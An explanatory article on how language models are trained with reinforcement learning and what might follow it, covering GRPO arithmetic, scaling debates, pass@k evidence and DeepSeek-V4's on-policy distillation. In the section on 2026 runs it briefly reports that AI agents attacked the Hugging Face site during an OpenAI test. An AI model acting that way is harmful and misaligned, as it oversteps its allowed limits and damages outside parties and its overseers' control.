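# Training techniques that could follow reinforcement learning in language models

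## How language models are trained today

A large language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers it uses to calculate these probabilities. Developers train in stages, each with its own data and measure of error. Since late 2024, they have credited much of the improvement in reasoning, and in long tasks where a model uses tools, to the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scoring rule rates the attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more probable.

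Researchers have since proposed a range of techniques to add to this stage or replace it. Most reuse parts of the existing pipeline, so it helps to know what those parts do. Few developers describe their pipeline in full, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of two models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The stages follow a typical order, although the models are small compared with the commercial models of 2026 and their budget may not be typical.

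### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining takes most of the computing. The model predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct tokens. The error is measured by cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives an error of 4.6.

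The larger Olmo 3 model was trained this way on about 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Two shorter stages followed. The first, midtraining, used 100 billion tokens chosen largely for mathematics, code and question answering. The second used another 100 billion tokens, including long documents, to extend the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. A reasoning model needs the larger window because its written reasoning takes up space in it.

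A language model's predictions depend on the text in its context window, so it can learn from that text without any change to its weights. It often does better on a problem when the prompt starts with a few solved examples, an effect called in-context learning. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a 3-billion-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model sorted 1.33% of word lists correctly without examples and 8.67% with them. The effect is unreliable, since examples lowered the model's score on a one-dimensional pattern puzzle from 4.67% to 2.00%, and it lasts only while the examples stay in the window. Training the model on the sorting task with reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, raised its score on that task to 53.33%.

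A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good responses. The objective is again cross-entropy, but in the training settings that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives for the earlier OLMo 2, only the response tokens count towards the error. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, the responses included long reasoning written by models. Because supervised fine-tuning uses text that the model did not write, the model gets little practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

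The stages overlap, and developers sometimes skip one. Olmo 3's midtraining data already contained instructions and written reasoning. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered questions straight after pretraining, and they suspect that the pretraining data included question-and-answer text. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek skipped supervised fine-tuning for its model R1-Zero and applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model.

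### Rewards from human preferences

Many requests have no single right response to imitate, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts from such comparisons. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The language model then produces responses, and the reward model scores them. Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible action, here the next token. One complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, is called a rollout.

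A reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it learned from. Liu and colleagues give this as the reason for a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average log ratio of each token's probability under the first distribution to its probability under the second, weighted by the first distribution's probabilities. If the policy gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and the starting model gave them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical.

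Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model. This method trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one.

### RLVR and the GRPO algorithm

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. For mathematics, the program compares the final answer with a known one, and for code, it runs unit tests. The reward is usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A fixed rule does not become less accurate as the policy changes, so Liu and colleagues drop the KL penalty, which also saves the memory needed for a copy of the starting model. Other developers keep a small KL penalty.

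The main algorithm at this stage is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, with rewards that still came from a reward model. A pass means more on a problem the model usually fails than on one it always solves, so the training program compares each reward with a baseline, which is the reward expected on that problem. The older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimates the baseline with an additional network about as large as the policy, while GRPO estimates it from a group of attempts at the same problem. With a group of eight attempts at a mathematics problem, one round runs as follows.

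1. The policy produces eight rollouts.
2. The checker marks them. Two are correct and six are wrong, so the mean reward is 0.25.
3. The training program subtracts the mean from each reward. The result is the advantage, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains as how much better an action is than the average. Each correct attempt gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.
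4. Every token of an attempt receives that attempt's advantage.
5. The program adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits the step. With a limit of 20%, a token in a correct attempt that started at a probability of 0.10 gets no further push once it has reached 0.12.

When all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

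In *DeepSeekMath*'s definition of GRPO, the third step also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Here that is 0.43, so +0.75 and −0.25 become +1.73 and −0.58. Liu and colleagues removed this division in a variant they call Dr. GRPO, which gives the +0.75 and −0.25 used above.

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage, mean subtracted (correct / wrong) | Advantage, also divided by standard deviation (correct / wrong) |
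|---|---|---|
| 0 | none / 0 | none / 0 |
| 1 | +0.88 / −0.13 | +2.65 / −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.73 / −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +1.00 / −1.00 |
| 8 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Liu and colleagues object that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that are nearly always solved or nearly always failed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, goes further and says the divided formula gives the most weight to prompts that are almost decided, which is true of single advantages but not of the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that with pass-or-fail rewards, the size of GRPO's update on a problem scales with the standard deviation, and that without the division it scales with the square of the standard deviation. An evenly split group therefore counts most in both cases. A group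 with one success in eight counts 66% as much as an even split under GRPO and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO.

It is unclear whether this matters much in practice. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the hardest quarter of problems reached a solve rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it, but the simulation gave each problem its own one-number policy and involved no language model. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared the variants on a language model with 1 billion weights and found differences no larger than those between two random seeds, though after only 80 training steps.

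In the fourth step, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same credit, without identifying which steps caused the success or failure (the problem of credit assignment). Each token of a false start that the model later abandoned still receives +0.75 if the final answer is correct, and sound reasoning before a mistake in the last line receives −0.25. Much of this error cancels over many rollouts because good steps appear more often in successful attempts, but the signal is still noisy, and a single pass or fail gives very little information about an attempt thousands of tokens long. The original formula also divides each attempt's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens receives a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens does. Liu and colleagues argue that this partly explains why responses grow longer during training, a trend many observers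 had interpreted as deeper reasoning.

Groups with no signal are common. Bay and Yearick calculated from recorded solve rates for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight attempts would be all correct or all wrong. For groups of 64, the figure would still be 17%. These figures are for one fixed model, and a stronger one would produce fewer all-wrong groups and more all-correct ones. Developers discard groups with no signal. The decentralised training run in *INTELLECT-2* (2025) kept sampling until it had a full batch of attempts with non-zero advantages, which required more generation for each training step.

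A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. If it solves a problem one time in twenty, its pass@8 is 34%, so about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts contain no correct answer. Liu and colleagues use pass@8 to judge whether a pretrained model is ready for reinforcement learning, because a model that never reaches a correct answer never earns a reward. All the models they tested passed, which fits the view that RLVR works partly by making models more reliable at what they could already do sometimes. Researchers disagree about how much more it can do.

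### Computing at training and at inference

Developers pay for training once, and the improved weights are then used for every later question. Running the finished model, called inference, costs money each time, and spending more on it does not change the weights. Two simple ways to spend more are to have the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or to have it make several attempts and keep one. Olmo 3 comes in a version that writes out its reasoning and a version that answers directly, which is faster but loses some of the benefit of reasoning.

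Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the right one. In programming, a test suite can do this, and a user with good tests gets close to the full pass@k. Without a checker, users usually take a majority vote, which fails when most attempts share the same mistake.

RLVR combines both kinds of computation, because the policy has to generate its own training material. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 attempts for each question, from a pool of about 144,000 questions. This training raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages and 9 days for everything after, on a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors. They later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors, which used about 113,000 processor-hours, or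 12% of what the main pretraining run had used.

Distillation can pass an ability to a student model without repeating the trial and error, but only from a teacher model that already has it. The student trains to match the teacher's token probabilities, or trains on text the teacher wrote. If the teacher gives "therefore" a probability of 0.7 and "but" 0.3 as the next word, the student trains towards both figures, whereas ordinary text would show it only the word the writer chose. The gains can be large. In a comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, a 32-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 70.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, while Qwen 2.5 of the same size scored 15.7%.

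### Replace, extend or supply

A candidate successor to RLVR can do one of three things, and the evidence it needs depends on which.

A successor to reinforcement learning can replace the reward-based stage with training on a different signal. One candidate is on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's token probabilities on the student's own attempts. A replacement has to perform as well as RLVR at the same cost. If the teacher was trained with RLVR, the comparison should include the cost of training the teacher.

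A technique that follows reinforcement learning can extend it, keeping the loop of attempt and reward but adding new data or a richer signal. Agashe and colleagues put solved examples into half of the training prompts and phase them out during training, so that more of the model's early attempts succeed. With the GRPO algorithm, this raised the score on word sorting from 53.33% to 75.67% and improved results on all five of their puzzle tasks. With a different reinforcement learning algorithm, it worsened results on two of the five, so an extension that works with one algorithm may not work with another.

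Another approach is to improve the models and tasks used in reinforcement learning while leaving the algorithm unchanged. Liu and colleagues found that additional mathematics pretraining raised the level a small Llama model could reach through reinforcement learning. In *DÉJÀQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) have the model rewrite its own training problems as it learns, and keep those with the highest value of p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the model solves the problem. This value is highest when the model succeeds half the time, which is also when a GRPO group provides the most training signal. Their 7-billion-weight model did better on mathematics problems than with standard reinforcement learning. However, rewriting can introduce errors into the answers, and the method has to replace part of its collection with clean problems at intervals.

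## How far reinforcement learning can be scaled

The case for a successor to RLVR depends on how much further RLVR training would improve models and what it would cost. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in three essays in the autumn of 2025 that the cheap gains had nearly run out. Other researchers have reported runs in which reinforcement learning kept improving models along a predictable curve, and the large laboratories have kept investing in it. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the published runs mostly concern small models and mathematics, while Ord worries about very long tasks and the total cost.

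### How much information a reward carries

Ord's first argument is about information. A pass-or-fail reward answers one yes-or-no question per attempt, and information theory measures the value of that answer in bits. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 this gives exactly 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. At p = 0.01, passes contribute 0.01 × 6.64 = 0.066 bits and failures 0.99 × 0.0145 = 0.014 bits, for a total of about 0.08 bits. A model that passes 99% of the time also gets only about 0.08 bits per attempt. Each attempt gives only one result, so the information per token falls as attempts get longer.

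| Chance of passing | Most bits per attempt | Per token, 10,000-token attempt | Per token, 1,000,000-token attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.00008 | 0.0000008 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.000008 | 0.00000008 |

Pretraining gives the model something to learn at every token. Ord estimates that it can learn at most 16 bits per token early on, when it cannot yet predict which of its roughly 100,000 tokens comes next, and at most about 3 bits per token for most of the run. If a reinforcement learning attempt yields 1 bit in total, 3 bits per token is 30,000 times as much as the model learns per token from an attempt of 10,000 tokens, which Ord takes as typical of the first reasoning models. It is 3 million times as much for an agent's attempt of a million tokens.

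Reinforcement learning works despite this, but Ord guesses that the shortage makes its gains narrower. A model can become very good at the tasks it practises while improving little elsewhere, like the game-playing systems of the 2010s, which could beat any human at Go but had to be retrained from scratch for another game. If he is right, a high score on a practised benchmark is weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than it was when pretraining drove the gains.

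The calculation gives a ceiling on what a model can learn, and Ord notes that real learning may fall well short of it in both kinds of training. Bits also differ in value. Whether a proof is correct matters more than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum, yet pretraining devotes much of its capacity to such wording. Developers can recover the factor of 12 between the top and bottom rows of the table by picking tasks near a 50% pass rate, but this does not address the length of attempts. Partial credit would add some information, though Ord doubts that a finer score yields more than a few useful bits. The argument is therefore a weak forecast of when progress will stop. It is more useful for identifying where a replacement could improve on reinforcement learning, because a teacher's token probabilities or a written correction can supply a signal at many points in an attempt.

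### Longer reasoning and the bill for it

For his second argument, about where the measured gains come from, Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, which he assumes was its starting point. He drew a line relating the reasoning model's score to the number of tokens it writes, then measured how far below that line the older model fell. This gap is the gain from training at equal output length. The rest of the improvement came from writing more, up to about 30 times as many tokens.

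| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had put the split between training and longer output at about half and half. They used Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode switched off to measure the effect of training alone. Ord replies that even in this mode the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, so part of the effect they credited to training came from extra length. Both estimates cover one pair of models from one company, and any other improvement between the two releases would count as an effect of reinforcement learning.

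Most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every question. This split does not show that reinforcement learning taught the model little, since Ord says the training made it possible to use the longer reasoning productively.

Ord's third argument concerns how much compute further training needs. OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows the score on AIME problems rising from about 33% to 66% as training compute grew a hundredfold, and from about 20% to 80% as inference compute grew a hundredfold. At that rate, training compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to raise the score from 20% to 80%. A later chart for o3 is roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile while it was a small part of the total compute. If it uses 1% as much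 compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord read a chart that xAI showed for Grok 4 in July 2025 as a sign that xAI had already reached this point.

Ord also estimates that a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning. That figure should carry little weight, because it multiplies several rough exchange rates and OpenAI published the o1 chart without numbers on its compute axis. One critic agrees that reinforcement learning mostly unlocks longer reasoning but denies that pretraining has stalled. The critic argues that a modest improvement was to be expected from GPT-4.5, which used only about ten times the compute of GPT-4, where earlier generations had grown a hundredfold. Ord grants that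 the underlying laws of pretraining may well still hold, but claims that companies have been getting less practical benefit from them.

### Fitted scaling curves

Ord had to work from company charts because developers rarely publish how results change with reinforcement learning compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured it directly, in a study done largely at Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on about 53,000 mathematics problems, held back 1,000 of them, and recorded the average pass rate on those every 100 steps. To the results they fitted an S-shaped curve:

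R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, and R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B is the steepness. With B = 2, about the value fitted for the paper's own recipe in one set of runs, the model has 50% of its eventual gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute and 94% at four times. Each further doubling adds much less than the one before.

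Such a curve is useful because it can predict the later results of a run from the earlier ones. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, then continued the run to 100,000. The later results fell close to the extrapolated line. The same held for a larger Llama 4 model, with the curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and the run extended to 45,000. Across three repeats of a shorter run, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02.

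The ceiling also depends on the developer's choices. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version of the recipe, because small rounding differences between the machines that generate text and the machines that train on it had been distorting the updates. Allowing responses of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and passed the small model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute the small model had used. Other details mattered less. Three ways of scaling the advantages, including those of GRPO and Dr. GRPO, performed about equally well. Removing components from the finished recipe one at a time left most runs near the same ceiling and mainly affected their speed.

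This answers part of Ord's case. A plateau in one run may reflect a faulty recipe or a small model, and developers can raise it by changing either. But the furthest extrapolation covers a factor of less than three, while Ord's argument concerns factors of ten or more. The curve also describes only one model trained repeatedly on one set of problems, and Khatri and colleagues tested that model on held-out problems from the same set. They report a consistent trend on AIME problems too, but leave open how well the gains carry over to other problems.

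In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted an S-curve and a straight line, both against the logarithm of compute, to the first 200 training steps of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. Afterwards, a version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code bent towards a plateau. Predictions held up well for mathematics but poorly for coding and planning. Early results therefore cannot show whether the ceiling is near, and the same is true of the straight lines in company charts.

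Pretraining also affects the returns from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to vary both stages at small scale. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion weights on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and applied GRPO to chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining error scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games also improved faster. For the 20-million-weight model, the best share of the total budget to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. A 1-billion-weight language model trained on mathematical text showed the same dependence on pretraining. These results suggest that the two stages complement each other, but the models are tiny by commercial standards, and the percentages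 probably do not carry over to larger ones.

### New abilities or better odds

These curves all track the average pass rate, which rises when a model learns to solve new problems or when it becomes more reliable on problems it used to solve only occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two by comparing pass@k before and after training. They reasoned that if training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the original however many attempts each gets.

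Yue and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, code and problems with images, before and after reinforcement learning. In most comparisons, the trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the originals caught up and overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On a mathematics set called Minerva, an original 32-billion-weight model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In a run that Yue and colleagues trained themselves, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 stayed well above its starting model at every number of attempts tested.

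Because a model given hundreds of attempts will guess some numerical answers correctly, the team checked the written reasoning by hand. The original model produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of the 25 hardest grade-school problems it could solve. Tests on code, where guessing rarely works, showed the same pattern. The team also claims that every line of reasoning in the trained model already existed in the original, but the evidence for this is thinner. It consists of the original model assigning high probability to the trained model's answers, measured on two problems with 16 responses each.

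Later work has found the same crossing in newer models. *What Broke & Why* describes a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that reinforcement learning finds essentially no new problems, but one model and a difference of 3.4 points are limited evidence for such a broad claim. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined models' internals and reports that training changed the final choice of output but left the internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

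The main reply came from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for far longer than usual. According to Khatri and colleagues, the run took about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks, and its developers reported solution strategies that the starting model could not reach. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reconciles this result with Yue and colleagues' findings by proposing that the model concentrates on answers that already work early in training and starts to explore when training is prolonged.

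A later test only partly supports ProRL. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on a set of puzzle tasks. On a leg-counting task, the ProRL model solved 28% of questions at the first attempt, against 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts, the starting model reached 40% and ProRL only 30%. On a few other tasks, including a planning puzzle called BoxNet, trained models solved questions that the originals never had. Across all the tasks, though, the trained models lost more solvable questions than they gained.

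Some of this disagreement comes from the measure. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is about 10%, so the problem will usually count as unsolvable. If training raises the rate to one in 100, pass@1024 exceeds 99.9% and the model seems to have gained a new ability, although it could already solve the problem occasionally. A fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000 looks like a lost ability for the same reason. In a simplified model of training, Cheng and colleagues prove more generally that coverage at N attempts depends mostly on problems with a success rate near 1/N, and that shifting probability among existing strategies can raise or lower it.

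In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, reinforcement learning lowered coverage on some tasks and raised it on others. After training on mathematics, their Qwen model usually had a higher pass@1 but a lower pass@1024 on mathematics benchmarks. On BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training set reversed the change in coverage on a programming benchmark. They also had a language model sort the solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question than the original, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24, but 12.7% of its responses followed a strategy absent from the original's 16 attempts at that question. The original may still use some of these strategies, since one it uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 attempts in 44% of cases.

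It is easier to show that reinforcement learning has taught a model something new when everything the model saw in pretraining is known. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) controlled the pretraining data by using an artificial language in which short strings stand for single symbols. They pretrained a small model on single replacements, one rule at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce long strings to one symbol within 256 tokens, rewarding only the correct final symbol. The step-by-step solutions to harder problems exceed this limit, so the model has to find shortcuts. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

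Because the rules were known, the team could classify every step. For about the first 5,000 iterations, the model mainly got better at single replacements. It then began to merge several replacements into one valid step, and by about iteration 12,500 merged steps outnumbered single ones. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts improved it faster at first but then levelled off, because the model learned to copy every step of a successful attempt, including invalid ones that happened to do no harm. GRPO also uses failed attempts, so it made invalid steps less likely if they were more common in those attempts. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights showed a similar change when it learned to simplify logic circuits.

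These experiments settle part of the dispute by showing that reinforcement learning can build procedures that a model practically never produced before, with at most one bit of reward per attempt, provided that pretraining supplied the components and training lasts long enough. However, the new procedures were compressed combinations of known rules, and the token limit made them necessary. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues similarly that, in natural language, reinforcement learning improves solvable sub-tasks until the model can chain them. The arithmetic favours this argument, because raising the success rate of each of ten steps from 30% to 90% raises the chance that all ten succeed from about six in a million to 35%. Whether that counts as a new ability or better odds is largely a matter of definition.

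It is unclear whether reinforcement learning gives agents new abilities. *KARL* (2026) trained an agent that searches for information, and after three rounds its best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in 16. *KARL* presents this as proof of new abilities. But in the Qwen3 example above, the trained model was also ahead at 16 attempts and fell behind only at 64, so *KARL*'s comparison may have used too few attempts to show this.

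Results from Shen and colleagues' chess models help explain why pass@k so often fails to improve. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, and at other times reinforced a wrong move that the model already favoured. For the larger models, the gains and losses roughly cancelled out at 16 attempts. This hardly matters to someone who asks once and takes the answer, but it matters a good deal for a system that draws thousands of attempts and checks them. It also matters for further training, because the model earns no reward on problems it has stopped solving.

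### Tasks that a model can repeat

Even if reinforcement learning keeps improving models, it needs suitable tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that many copies of the model can attempt it in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulation that behaves the same way each time.

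Coding meets this condition. A developer can take a software project with a missing feature, copy it a thousand times and let a thousand agents try to add the feature. Ordering something from an online shop is just as easy to check, but the shop will block a thousand automated customers, so the developer has to build a replica of the site first. Patel blames this for much of the slow progress he sees in computer use. He expects this obstacle to shrink as models learn to build the replicas themselves.

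Patel sees no such workaround for starting a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The results can take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same situation with one decision changed. GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the average reward from several attempts at the same problem, so a single attempt gives it nothing to compare. Learning from one-off events would require a method that needs far fewer examples, and Patel's preferred solution is to update models from the work they do after release.

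According to Patel, the laboratories are betting that this will not be necessary. The argument is that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will acquire general skills, such as planning, recovering from errors and picking up new information within a session. It could then apply those skills to work that nobody can simulate. Pretraining is a respectable precedent, because more data and compute overcame many problems there that researchers had thought fundamental. Patel treats whether the bet will succeed as an open empirical question, and nobody has published a test at close to the intended scale.

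Smaller tests give mixed results. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, training on mathematics always improved performance in mathematics, but on many other tasks it had opposite effects on a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model. Adding coding problems improved coding but brought no general benefit. Results from two subjects are weak evidence about training on thousands of environments, but they are a reason not to assume that skills transfer on their own. Chetan Rane, who leads work on agents and reinforcement learning environments at the data company Scale AI, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that some generalization happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". His company sells such environments, so he has no obvious reason to understate what they can do.

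Reinforcement learning may also be hard to scale to longer tasks. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, an essay in a newsletter on model training, developers already trained on answers of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, and some hoped to reach 1 million to 100 million. Its author takes OpenAI's description of Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports from web searches, as a sign that training improved the separate skills involved rather than the whole task from start to finish. He leans towards pessimism about rewards that arrive only after hours or days, but recalls that many researchers once expected mathematics and code to need rewards for every step, and that a simpler method without them prevailed.

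### What the large runs of 2026 show

The laboratories have continued to invest in reinforcement learning. Rane told Kantrowitz in February 2026 that it made up more than half of Scale AI's training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Cheng and colleagues cite an April report from Meta that the training score of its model Muse Spark rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI put its "largest planned frontier reinforcement learning runs" on hold in August, after its agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says that the company restarted its large run on 28 August under stricter security. It attributes the delay to safety and security and does not mention disappointing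 returns.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, kept rising in 2026 at about its earlier rate. So far, it shows no sign of the slowdown in overall progress that some readers might have expected from Ord's essays.

Neither fact isolates the contribution of reinforcement learning. A large planned run shows what a company expects to gain, and competition could justify the expense even if each further point costs much more than the last. The index scores finished models, which may also differ from their predecessors in pretraining, data, architecture, distillation and the number of tokens they use per question. A steady rise in the index is therefore equally compatible with strong returns from reinforcement learning and with weak returns offset by gains elsewhere.

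To separate these, a laboratory would have to train copies of one pretrained model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning, then compare them at a fixed number of tokens on tasks outside the training set. Khatri et al. and Cheng et al. did parts of this with models of 8 to 14 billion parameters. Companies with frontier models could do it too, but Ord points out that outsiders cannot, because a public release combines all the changes.

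## DeepSeek-V4: specialists merged by on-policy distillation

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on DeepSeek's V4 models, describes in detail how the company replaced a reinforcement learning stage with on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, a student model generates its own attempts and learns to match a teacher model's token probabilities at every position. DeepSeek used this method to combine more than ten specialist models into one. DeepSeek still trained the specialists with reinforcement learning, so the new method depends on that earlier stage.

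### How DeepSeek trains and merges the specialists

V4 comes in two sizes, Pro with 1.6 trillion weights and Flash with 284 billion. After pretraining, DeepSeek trains a separate model for each of several domains, including mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It trains each model first with supervised fine-tuning on examples from its domain, then with GRPO using rewards designed for that domain. Programs score the tasks that are easy to check. For the others, the model itself grades attempts against a written rubric, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve the grading too. DeepSeek also trains separate specialists for V4's three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own context window and penalty for long answers.

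The pipeline for the previous model, V3.2, also trained specialists, but it included a mixed reinforcement learning stage, in which one model was trained on tasks from several domains together. DeepSeek kept most of that pipeline for V4 but replaced the mixed stage. It says it did this because performance often drops when developers combine skills through mixed reinforcement learning or by merging the weights of several models.

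In the new stage, the student answers prompts from all the domains. Its loss is a weighted sum of its distances from the teachers:

loss = w₁ · KL(student ‖ teacher 1) + … + w_N · KL(student ‖ teacher N)

The weights w₁ to w_N usually reflect how important each specialist is. The student is meant to follow the mathematics specialist on mathematics problems and the coding specialist on programming tasks.

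### The reverse-KL loss on three tokens

The distance in this formula is the reverse KL divergence. At each position in the student's text, it compares the two models' probabilities for the next token:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. "Reverse" means that the student's probabilities do the weighting. Take a vocabulary of only three tokens:

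| Token | Student p | Teacher q | ln(p/q) | p · ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.5 | +0.336 | +0.236 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.693 | −0.139 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | | 0.097 |

The loss is about 0.097 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Training reduces it by making A less probable and B more probable. Weighting by the teacher's probabilities instead would give 0.109. The two directions of KL divergence differ more when the teacher divides its probability among several good continuations. Reverse KL penalizes the student only slightly for leaving out one of them, but heavily for putting probability on a token to which the teacher assigns very little.

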